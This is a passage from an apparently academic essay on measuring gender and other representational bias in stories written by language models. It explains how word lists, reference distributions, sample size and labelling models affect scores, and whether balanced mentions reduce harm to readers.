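*Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) extended the approach to adjectives, numerals and verbs. Derner and Batistič labelled 86 Czech and 101 Slovenian sentences themselves, and the best models reached F1 scores of 0.83 (GPT-4.1) and 0.79 (a version of GPT-4o) on them. They then measured stories by a range of models, four of which are shown here.

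| Model that wrote the stories | Male words per female word, Czech | Male words per female word, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5.11 | 2.22 |

These ratios count gender-marked words, not people. In Czech, "old teacher" counts twice because both the adjective and the noun show gender, and a verb can add a third count. The Czech figures are therefore in different units from English ones.

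Researchers who label words in context also have to decide how to count the masculine generics that *Man Made Language Models?* examines, such as *profesores* for a mixed group of teachers. Derner and Batistič count them as male because experiments have found that native speakers tend to picture men when they read them. That makes sense for a study of what readers imagine, but a researcher who wants to know who is in the story would count a mixed group as mixed. The same choice arises with *man* in English, and researchers have to make it themselves whether they use a word list or a labelling model.

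The accuracy figures are good, but the measured gender shares could still be distorted. The F1 scores for Czech and Slovenian both pool the two genders, so they don't show whether the models missed more women than men. The validation sets are also small, and the models processed one sentence at a time, without some of the context the method is meant to use. Newer models would probably do better, but researchers would have to check this for each language, because GPT-4.1 was the best of five models in Czech but third in Slovenian.

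A labelling model may also make the same mistakes as the model under test, which is why Derner and Batistič used different models to write the stories and to label them. If a company withdraws the labelling model, nobody can repeat the measurement exactly. A word list avoids both problems, and its faults are easier to find. Anyone who reads HELM's appendix can spot the faulty entry *femen*, but finding a consistent error in a model's labels requires people to label the text again.

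For gender in English stories, a list of pronouns and common gendered nouns is probably good enough for a first count, provided someone labels a sample to check it. The case for labelling everything is much stronger in Czech or Spanish, for non-binary characters, and for attributes such as religion, where the default group often goes unnamed.

### Tests for a word list

A word list should come with a record of who compiled it, which texts they used, why they compiled it, and what later users changed. HELM partly meets this standard by printing its lists and naming the papers they came from. A reader can trace *femen* to the earlier list but can't find out why *wife* is missing.

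The list also needs testing against human labels. People who haven't seen the list should mark every reference to a member of each group in a sample of the output. The researcher then calculates precision and recall separately for each group, because a pooled figure can hide the unequal errors that distort the shares. The researcher can also use the results to correct the counts. In the example at the start, dividing 90 male mentions by 0.9 and 60 female mentions by 0.6 gives 100 of each.

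The sample has to contain enough references to each group. With 100 labelled references to a group, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A random sample may contain almost no references to a group that rarely appears, so the researcher would have to look for texts likely to mention it.

The researcher should also repeat the count with other lists. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* repeats its measurement with two other lists, one of pronouns and words for people's roles, such as *aunt* and *grandfather*, and one of first names only. Agreement between lists with no words in common is better evidence than agreement between a list and a shortened copy of itself. But it can't replace the human labels, because a list of pronouns and a list of first names could agree closely while both missed every character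 whom the text calls only "the nurse".

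## How far the score moves when only the choices change

A researcher can measure how much a bias score depends on its inputs by keeping the generated text fixed and changing one choice at a time. The four short texts in HELM's worked example are convenient for this because they contain only seven listed words: *his*, *he*, *his*, *father* and *son* for men, and *her* and *daughter* for women. Their score against equal shares is 0.214.

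### One change at a time

Each row below makes one change to that calculation. The numbers in brackets show the difference between each group's share and its reference share.

| What changes | Counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 male, 2 female | ½ × (0.214 + 0.214) | 0.214 |
| Reference becomes 33.0% women | 5 male, 2 female | ½ × (0.044 + 0.044) | 0.044 |
| Lists lose their family terms | 3 male, 1 female | ½ × (0.250 + 0.250) | 0.250 |
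| A third group joins, with no mentions | 5 male, 2 female, 0 other | ½ × (0.381 + 0.048 + 0.333) | 0.381 |
| Unit becomes texts with at least one listed word | 3 male, 2 female | ½ × (0.100 + 0.100) | 0.100 |

The highest score is almost nine times the lowest, although the texts are the same throughout.

Women make up 33.0% of American chief executives. This is close to the 28.6% of mentions that are female, so the score falls almost to zero. Changing the reference doesn't always matter this much. Women make up 49.8% of American residents, and using that figure would give a score of 0.212.

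Removing the family terms raises the score because *father*, *son* and *daughter* are more evenly balanced than the four remaining pronouns. With a reference of 33.0% women, the same change would raise the score from 0.044 to 0.080. The increase is 0.036 with either reference, which is about a sixth of the larger original score and about 80% of the smaller one.

Adding a third group, such as non-binary people, raises the maximum score from 0.5 to 0.667, which explains part of the increase. But the score also rises as a fraction of its maximum, from 43% to 57%. The effect would be much smaller with a reference based on population. If non-binary people had the 1.7% share that Shieh and colleagues took from survey data, and women and men split the rest equally, the score would be ½ × (0.223 + 0.206 + 0.017) = 0.223. The choice of groups therefore matters more when the reference uses equal shares.

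### Lists of unequal length

List length can affect the score even if a model has no preference for any group. HELM's Hispanic list has 16 surnames where the other two have 20, so a model that wrote every surname equally often would have shares of 0.357, 0.357 and 0.286, and would score:

½ × (0.024 + 0.024 + 0.048) = 0.048

Dividing each group's count by the length of its list would correct for this. HELM's printed equations omit this step, but Görge and colleagues describe HELM as including it. The difference doesn't affect gender scores, because both gender lists have 20 words. For race, anyone can check by running HELM's released code on a text that contains each surname once. The score will be 0.048 if the code follows the printed equations and 0 if it corrects for list length.

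Even for race, the correction can move the score by at most 0.056. It multiplies the Hispanic count by 20/16, or 1.25, relative to the other two, which raises the Hispanic share by no more than that amount. On HELM's questions about stories, one group had all the mentions for most models, so the correction leaves their maximum scores unchanged.

Real words differ greatly in frequency, so the length of a list matters less than the surname example suggests. Görge and colleagues tested this on training text, using lists of 83 words for young people, 81 for old people and 19 for middle-aged people. When they cut each list to its 19 most frequent words, the score changed by only 0.0083, because the words that supplied most of the mentions remained. Dividing each count by the length of its list would have been more drastic, multiplying the middle-aged count by more than four relative to the count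 for young people.

In a check of how soon the gender score stabilises, adding another word changed the score by less than 0.00001 once each list had its 30 most frequent words. The full lists had 142 words each, so if every later change was that small, the remaining words could move the score by only about 0.001 in total. Dropping the family terms from HELM's example has a much larger effect because they account for three of the seven mentions. A word's effect on the score depends on how many mentions it supplies and how unevenly they fall between the groups.

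### Scores that arise by chance

A model with no preference will still score above 0 in a small sample. Suppose it independently chooses a male or female word seven times, with equal probability each time. The 128 possible sequences are then equally likely.

| Split of the seven mentions | Sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 6 to 1 | 14 | 0.357 |
| 5 to 2 | 42 | 0.214 |
| 4 to 3 | 70 | 0.071 |

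The average over all 128 sequences is 0.156, and a score of 0 is impossible because seven is odd. This model would score 0.214 or more about 45% of the time. With two female mentions out of seven, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying female share runs from 4% to 71%. That range includes all the references used so far, so these four texts aren't enough to show that a model departs from any of them.

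With two groups and equal shares, chance alone produces an average score of about 0.4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent mentions. That is 0.040 for 100 mentions and 0.004 for 10,000. For three groups the figure is about 0.56/√*n*, so a race score based on a few dozen surnames is very noisy. The LLaMA-2 answers that Doan and colleagues analysed had 5,721 gendered words and a score of about 0.069. If the words had been independent, chance would have produced about 0.005.

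Words in a story aren't independent, however. Once a model has made a character a woman, the pronouns for that character are nearly all *she* and *her*. Suppose one character accounts for five of the seven mentions and another for two. If each is equally likely to be a man or a woman, they have the same gender half the time, which gives a score of 0.5, and differ half the time, which gives 0.214. The average is 0.357, more than twice the figure for seven independent mentions. In HELM's texts, the seven mentions are spread over six characters, only one of whom is mentioned twice, and the same calculation gives 0.179.

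The problem remains in larger samples. If 100 characters have seven pronouns each, the sample contains 700 pronouns but only 100 choices of gender. Chance alone produces an average score of 0.040, but treating all 700 pronouns as independent gives 0.015. Longer stories add pronouns without adding many characters, so asking for more stories is a better way to make the score more precise.

The researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts. Each resample draws texts at random from the original sample, with replacement, until it has the same number of texts. The researcher then recalculates the shares, and repeats this a few thousand times. All the pronouns in a text stay together, so the spread of the results reflects the number of texts, not the number of words. An interval for each group's share is easier to interpret than one for the score, because a random excess of either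 gender raises the score.

### The AP-Bench experiment

Zheng and colleagues changed the reference while holding a much larger set of outputs fixed. Their benchmark, AP-Bench, covers six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) in 12 places, from the United States and Brazil to Nigeria, India and China. Half the prompts asked for a short story and half for a description of a character. Half left the character's identity entirely open, while the rest told the model to state gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but didn't say what they should be. Each model responded 30 times to every combination:

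6 models × 12 places × 6 roles × 2 formats × 2 kinds of prompt × 30 = 51,840 outputs

AP-Bench doesn't use word lists. Another language model labelled the main character in each output, with instructions to rely on explicit statements and not to guess from names or jobs. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 432 outputs without seeing the model's labels. Compared with the researcher's labels, the model had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.945.

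When the researchers asked each model 30 times for an American chief executive, 77% to 100% of each model's characters were women. The total variation distance is 0.44 to 0.67 from the job share of 33.0%, and 0.27 to 0.50 from either the resident share of 49.8% or an equal split. Thirty characters are enough to establish the direction of the difference, because even for the model with 77%, the 95% interval of about 59% to 88% is above all three references.

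The main results leave out gender and cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, using the prompts that asked for them. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, mᵢ = (pᵢ + rᵢ)/2:

divergence = ½ × sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × sum of rᵢ log₂(rᵢ/mᵢ)

Zheng and colleagues calculated this for each cell, meaning one attribute for one role, place and format. They kept the 228 of 264 possible cells in which every model had given at least 20 usable labels. They averaged the cells within each place, then the places within each attribute, then the three attributes. To test how much their population reference mattered, they replaced it with equal shares for the same categories.

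| Model | Population shares | Equal shares | Change in the average | Average size of change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | −0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | −0.041 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | −0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | −0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.069 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | −0.070 | 0.333 |

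The averages fall by 0.07 or less, but the typical cell changes by 0.28 to 0.36. Some cells rise while others fall, so most of the change cancels out in the averages. In the United States population figures, for example, 94% of adults are heterosexual. Against those figures, a set of characters who were all heterosexual would score about 0.03, and a set who were all gay or lesbian would score 0.93. Against equal shares for the four sexual orientation categories, both sets would score 0.55. Switching to equal shares therefore makes the first set look much worse and the second much better.

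The models' characters were closer to the second set. Their scores for sexual orientation against population shares ranged from 0.776 to 0.933, which is possible only if most characters weren't heterosexual. The prompts may have contributed to this, since an instruction to state a character's orientation could suggest that it should be unusual. Changing the reference distribution moved the scores for sexual orientation the most, by an average of 0.411 to 0.488 per cell, and the scores for race the least, by 0.135 to 0.217.

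To see how often the change would alter a conclusion, Zheng and colleagues classified each cell as close to the reference or not, using cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of cells, weighted as in the main score, changed classification, depending on the model and the cut-off. The researchers chose these cut-offs for illustration, not as standards of fairness.

The ranking of the models was more stable. Gemini came closest to both references, and the only change in order was that Claude and Qwen swapped the last two places. Qwen was already ahead of Claude when the reference mixed 80% population shares with 20% equal shares. The results are therefore more reliable for identifying which model is closest overall than for judging whether a model is close to the reference for a particular role and place.

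The way the researchers averaged the cells affected the overall score about as much as the reference did. If all 228 cells had counted equally, the scores against population shares would have been 0.05 to 0.09 lower, because religion has the lowest scores and accounts for 131 of the cells. The formula has less effect on the ranking. With total variation distance, the scores range from 0.639 to 0.721, and the order changes only in that GPT-5.6 moves ahead of Llama.

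A smaller test compared the gender of characters in American stories with job statistics instead of the resident population. Each model's average score rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, but the average change per role was 0.14 to 0.17, because some roles' scores rose and others fell. For example, if all of a model's nurses are women, they are closer to the job statistics than to the population, but if all of its engineers are women, they are further from the job statistics.

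Zheng and colleagues note that they tested only six models in one language, examined one attribute at a time and measured divergence, not harm. They use equal shares to test sensitivity and don't consider them an equally justified target. Only one person checked the labels, so the check could share a systematic error with the labelling model. When the researchers simulated errors in up to 20% of the labels, the main scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 and the average changes per cell from 0.26 to 0.38.

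The results also depend on whether the prompt asks for the attributes. When the prompts left identity open, the texts so rarely stated race, religion or sexual orientation that only gender had enough labels to compare. In a separate experiment with 6,480 outputs, women made up 79% of Gemini's characters when the prompt left identity open, 48% when it asked only for gender and 67% when it asked for all four attributes.

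### What to publish with the score

A score of 0.214 could come from counting seven words or 70,000. Researchers should publish the number of texts, the number that contain no listed word, and the count for every word on every list, so that readers can judge the score. Readers can then remove a doubtful word, merge two groups or apply a different reference distribution without running the model again, but they need the texts themselves to test a longer list.

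The report should give an interval for each group's share, based on resampling whole texts, and the score that a model matching the reference would get by chance in a sample of the same size. An observed score of 0.20 is weak evidence of bias if the chance score is 0.15, but strong evidence if the chance score is 0.004.

Recomputing the score with at least one other word list and one other reference distribution shows whether a finding depends on those choices. The researcher should report these results for each role or place as well as overall, because an average can stay almost the same when most of the scores in it change.

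## Whether balanced mentions mean less harm

A bias score can be precise and stable without measuring harm. A reference distribution is worth matching only if distance from it is associated with harm to the people concerned. There are two reasons to think it is: leaving a group out may be a harm in itself, and the mix of people that readers see may change what they believe. The main reason for doubt is that a model can mention women as often as men and still portray them in stereotyped ways.

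### Absence as a harm

Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, count erasure as a harm whether or not anyone intended it. They give the example of surgeons in the United States. Fewer are women than men, but a system that never mentions a female surgeon hides the women who do the job. They want output to reflect the diversity that exists, "independent of statistical presence".

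*I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how people experience pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, takes its title from a complaint about being absent. If absence is itself the harm, it can occur without changing any reader's beliefs. Corvi and colleagues also hold that a system entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment it generates the text. A supporter of mention counts can then argue that the count comes close to measuring the harm directly. But someone still has to argue that a particular pattern of absence is wrong, and the bridge premises that Zheng and colleagues set out are meant to supply that argument.

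The argument about surgeons, like the earlier one about making small groups visible, supports a minimum share rather than any of the usual reference distributions. Dev and colleagues also say a test for erasure should start from a hypothesis, based on historical inequities, about which group a system is likely to leave out. HELM's score has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is mentioned too little and can't be used alone to test such a hypothesis.

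### Exposure and belief

The other reason is the empirical claim, made in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), that a system's output can affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society.

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found that image search results exaggerated stereotypes and showed too few women. The researchers also tested whether such results affect beliefs, in an experiment described in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). Volunteers answered questions about a job, including how many men and women did it. Two weeks later they saw manipulated search results and answered the same questions again. The images accounted for 7% of the second set of estimates.

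If that means people gave the images a weight of 7% and their earlier belief 93%, the effect of one exposure is small. Someone who thought that 20% of a profession were women, and then saw results in which 50% were, would raise the estimate to about 22%. *An Image of Society* (2021) found that women made up 42% of the people in image results for a field where they held half the jobs. Seeing that eight-point gap once would lower an accurate estimate by about half a point. Many exposures might add up to more, but Kay and colleagues did not test long-term changes.

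People may be easier to influence when they know little about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio ran three studies, with 128 to 137 participants each, using fake screenshots of Google searches for unfamiliar professions. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, participants who saw more gender-balanced results were more likely to think that women dominated the profession and chose to hire more women. The hiring result matters because it links what people saw to a decision about who gets a resource, in this case a job.

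These experiments used pictures, and text probably has a weaker effect. *Online images amplify gender bias*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, examined 3,495 social categories, such as *nurse* and *banker*, and found stronger gender bias in online images than in online text. According to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, the researchers then had 450 people look up occupations in either Google Images or Google News. Those who searched for images were more likely to report gender-biased associations afterwards. A sentence about a plumber can leave out the person's gender, which a photograph nearly always suggests. None of these experiments tested stories written by a language model.

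The results give some reason to care about the mix of men and women, but the best mix depends on the aim. If the aim is for readers to have accurate beliefs about the workforce, the occupational reference is the natural choice, because people's estimates move towards what they see. If the aim is for employers to hire more women, the study of unfamiliar professions supports showing more women than skewed search results do. The study only weakly supports equal shares, because it doesn't show that the benefit stops at half.

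A baseline drawn from human-written text has the least support, because it keeps whatever skew readers already see in that writing. The experiments offer little guidance on using population figures as the reference for race or religion, because they tested beliefs about gender in jobs, not about who lives in a country.

Kay and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to search results that matched the stereotype for a job. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of harm, and a developer who relied on it could choose the more stereotyped mix.

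### More women, described differently

Some newer models no longer underrepresent women in text about work. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 on 63 occupations. They asked for personas and biographies without stating a gender, and collected 100 texts for each prompt and occupation.

Mickel and colleagues assigned each text a gender by counting pronouns and titles such as *Mr.* and *Ms.* They classified a text as being about a woman if female pronouns outnumbered both male and neutral ones. If the text contained no term for a non-binary identity, female pronouns only had to outnumber male ones. The same rules applied to men, with male and female swapped. They classified a text as being about a non-binary person if it contained a term for a non-binary identity and neutral pronouns outnumbered both male and female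 ones. They discarded texts that fit none of these rules.

On a validation set, the method correctly classified 99.9% of texts about women, 99.8% about men and 99.7% about non-binary people. Nearly all the failures were texts it left unclassified. This was an easy test, though, because the prompts had stated the gender, and a model asked to write about a woman will almost always use *she*. When the prompts left gender open, the method discarded about a fifth of GPT-3.5's texts.

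| Model | Texts assigned a gender | Non-binary characters | Women in mostly male occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5% | none in any occupation | often a small share |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.3% | none in 35 of 63 occupations | more often a majority |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 98.2% | none in any occupation | higher than in GPT-3.5 overall |

On average, the models wrote about more women than men, and more women than US labour statistics would predict. In 2020, by contrast, GPT-3 had leaned male for most jobs. The pattern continues in the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which also portrayed most American chief executives as women.

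The models' shares were still far from equal after the shift. Women's share often reached 90% to 100% in jobs that women already dominate, and it barely changed between models for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters. Non-binary people remained almost absent. Their share exceeded the 1.6% that Mickel and colleagues give for the US population in only 12 occupations, all in GPT-4o mini's output.

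To study how the models described people, Mickel and colleagues looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. Among GPT-4o mini's engineers, *empowered* and *young* marked women, while *startup* and *technical* marked men. They then compared these words with the ones that marked women and men when the prompt did state a gender. They removed pronouns, turned the remaining words into embeddings and calculated:

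distance(C, T) = the average, over all words in set C, of the distance to the nearest word in set T

portrayal score = distance(C, words marking stated women) − distance(C, words marking stated men)

Here C is the set of words that mark one gender when the prompt leaves gender open. A negative score means these words are more like the ones a model uses when asked for a woman. Women and men had significantly different scores in all three models. The words also matched those used for the stated genders more closely in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o mini wrote about more women. The analysis covers only occupations in which each gender had at least 10% of the texts, so it leaves out the most lopsided ones.

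Words about empathy, yoga, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were associated with women across many occupations, and words about sport were associated with men. Mickel and colleagues argue that even praise can do harm. If biographies of women keep stressing how they overcame barriers, readers may conclude that individual effort is enough and that institutions needn't change.

A critic could reply that *inspiring* is a compliment, and that women in some jobs do face barriers. Mickel and colleagues didn't test readers. They measured differences in the text and relied on social science to link them to harm, so their evidence has the same gap as a mention count. Not all the differences followed stereotypes. In another version of the paper, they report that words about family marked men more often than women.

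Adding women to a model's output may increase the number of stereotyped portrayals. Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of engineers, 200 of them about women, and 30% of the biographies of women follow a stereotype. If the developer raises women's share to half and changes nothing else, the gender score falls from 0.3 to 0, but the number of women portrayed with the stereotype rises from 60 to 150, and the number portrayed without it rises from 140 to 350. Whether readers are better off depends on whether they respond to the number of stereotyped portrayals, the proportion of women who are stereotyped, or the total number of women they see.

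### More women, in the same order

Chen and colleagues studied a different kind of stereotype, the association of jobs with women or men. They had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. They ranked the occupations by men's share and compared the ranking with two others, one based on US labour statistics and the other on people's ratings of how male or female each job seems.

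They compared rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the fraction of occupation pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with stereotype ratings | Average difference from men's real share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
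| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.70 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.61 | 0.69 | −28.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.62 | 0.72 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.67 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.64 | −22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −19.5 |

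All ten models wrote a smaller share of men than the labour statistics report, yet they still ranked jobs by share of women much as people do. This is possible because a model can raise women's share in every job without changing the order of the jobs. Counting mentions across all the stories would show the surplus of women but not the ranking.

The ranking alone is weak evidence of a stereotype. People's ideas about jobs partly reflect who does them, so a model that matched the workforce statistics exactly would probably also agree well with the ratings. Every model agreed better with the ratings than with the statistics, which does suggest a stereotype, but the gap for GPT-4o is only 0.03 and the ratings date from 2003.

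Chen and colleagues suspect that later training on example answers and human feedback caused the surplus of women. In GPT-2 XL, which predates the wide use of such training, 82% of the main characters were men. But that model is also older and learned from different text, so the comparison can't show which difference was the cause. Gadhia and colleagues found better evidence in successive versions of OLMo 3, where women's share rose with each stage of training.

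The surplus of women does not extend to every group that used to be left out. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, found that GPT-4 overrepresented culturally dominant religions and castes far beyond their share of the population, even when prompts encouraged diversity. Nguyen and colleagues found erasure, stereotypes and one-dimensional portrayals in stories about national origin. For marginalised religions, castes and national origins, a mention count may still reveal a real shortage.

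### Matching a measure to a harm

Researchers often don't say what a bias measure is for. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) started from 1,181 papers in the main archive of language technology research and reviewed 146 that proposed a bias measure. They checked whether each paper gave readers enough information to act on a result, including the motivation for the measure, what it counts as bias, the range of possible scores, the ideal score, the intended use and an assessment of reliability. Many of these items, such as intended use and reliability, were often unclear or missing.

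Their example of a result that people could act on comes from a tool for screening job applications that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company learned that the tool marked down CVs containing the word *women's*, which showed who might be harmed and how. Amazon tried to correct the tool and later abandoned it. By comparison, a developer can't tell from a gender score of 0.2 for a set of stories whom the imbalance harms. Changing the proportions, the obvious response, could leave the descriptions as stereotyped as before.

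Dev and colleagues propose that researchers name the harm a measure is meant to detect. They sorted 43 existing measures by five harms and linked most of those that test gender through occupations to both erasure and stereotyping. They acknowledge that other readers might sort the measures differently. Mention counts cover little of the five harms.

| Harm | Meaning | What a mention count can detect |
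|---|---|---|
| Erasure | A group lacks adequate representation | A shortage of mentions, if the group is on the lists |
| Stereotyping | Overgeneralised beliefs about a group | Uneven pairing of groups with jobs, but not stereotyped descriptions |
| Disparagement | Treating a group as less worthy of respect | Nothing, since an insult counts as a mention |
| Dehumanisation | Portraying people as less than human | Nothing |
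| Unequal quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Nothing |

A model's performance on one kind of harm may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. GenderBench, a set of gender bias tests, grades 12 models from A to D. Eleven got an A for decision-making, but all 12 got a C or D for creative writing. The two that got a D for writing, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3, both got an A for decision-making.

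Evidence about a single model can also be mixed. Mickel and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini preferred female job candidates, and another in which GPT-3.5 suggested higher salaries for men. The surplus of women in GPT-3.5's biographies fits the first result but gives no reason to expect the second.

### Testing a mention score against a harm

A mention score is valid as a measure of harm if it predicts a harm that researchers have measured independently. Bommasani and Liang validated their measures against employment data. Those data don't meet this standard because they record who holds a job, not how a model's text affects people.

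Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that most definitions of representational harm focus on observable behaviour and leave the causal link to a system's output implicit. They locate the harm in changes to what people think and feel. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these changes, including a four-item scale of perceived competence and scales for social anxiety and for feeling part of a group.

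An experiment could combine such questionnaires with the methods used for image search:

1. Researchers generate sets of stories about a little-known job, with women as 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80% of the characters.
2. They make a second version of each set in which they reassign the characters' genders at random, keeping the proportions, so that the descriptions no longer depend on gender.
3. They assign readers to the ten sets at random, then ask them to estimate women's share of the job and choose whom to hire. Women who read the stories also rate how well they could do the job themselves.

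The results could help to choose between references. If distance from equal shares predicts a harm, the harm should be lowest at 50% and increase on both sides. If 35% of the people in the job are women, errors in readers' estimates might be lowest in the 35% set, which would favour the occupational reference for predicting those errors. If hiring shifts steadily towards women as their share of the characters rises, that share would predict hiring better than distance from any reference between 20% and 80%. If readers react to the descriptions but hardly at all to the proportions, a mention count would not measure what affects them.

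The effects may be hard to detect. Suppose the stories shift readers' estimates by 2.1 percentage points, as in the example of the person who goes from 20% to about 22%, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment would need about 800 readers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Asking each reader for an estimate before and after, as Kay and colleagues did, would reduce that number. Chien and Danks point out that an effect too small to matter for one person, such as a slightly lower chance of applying for a job, can matter across a whole group.
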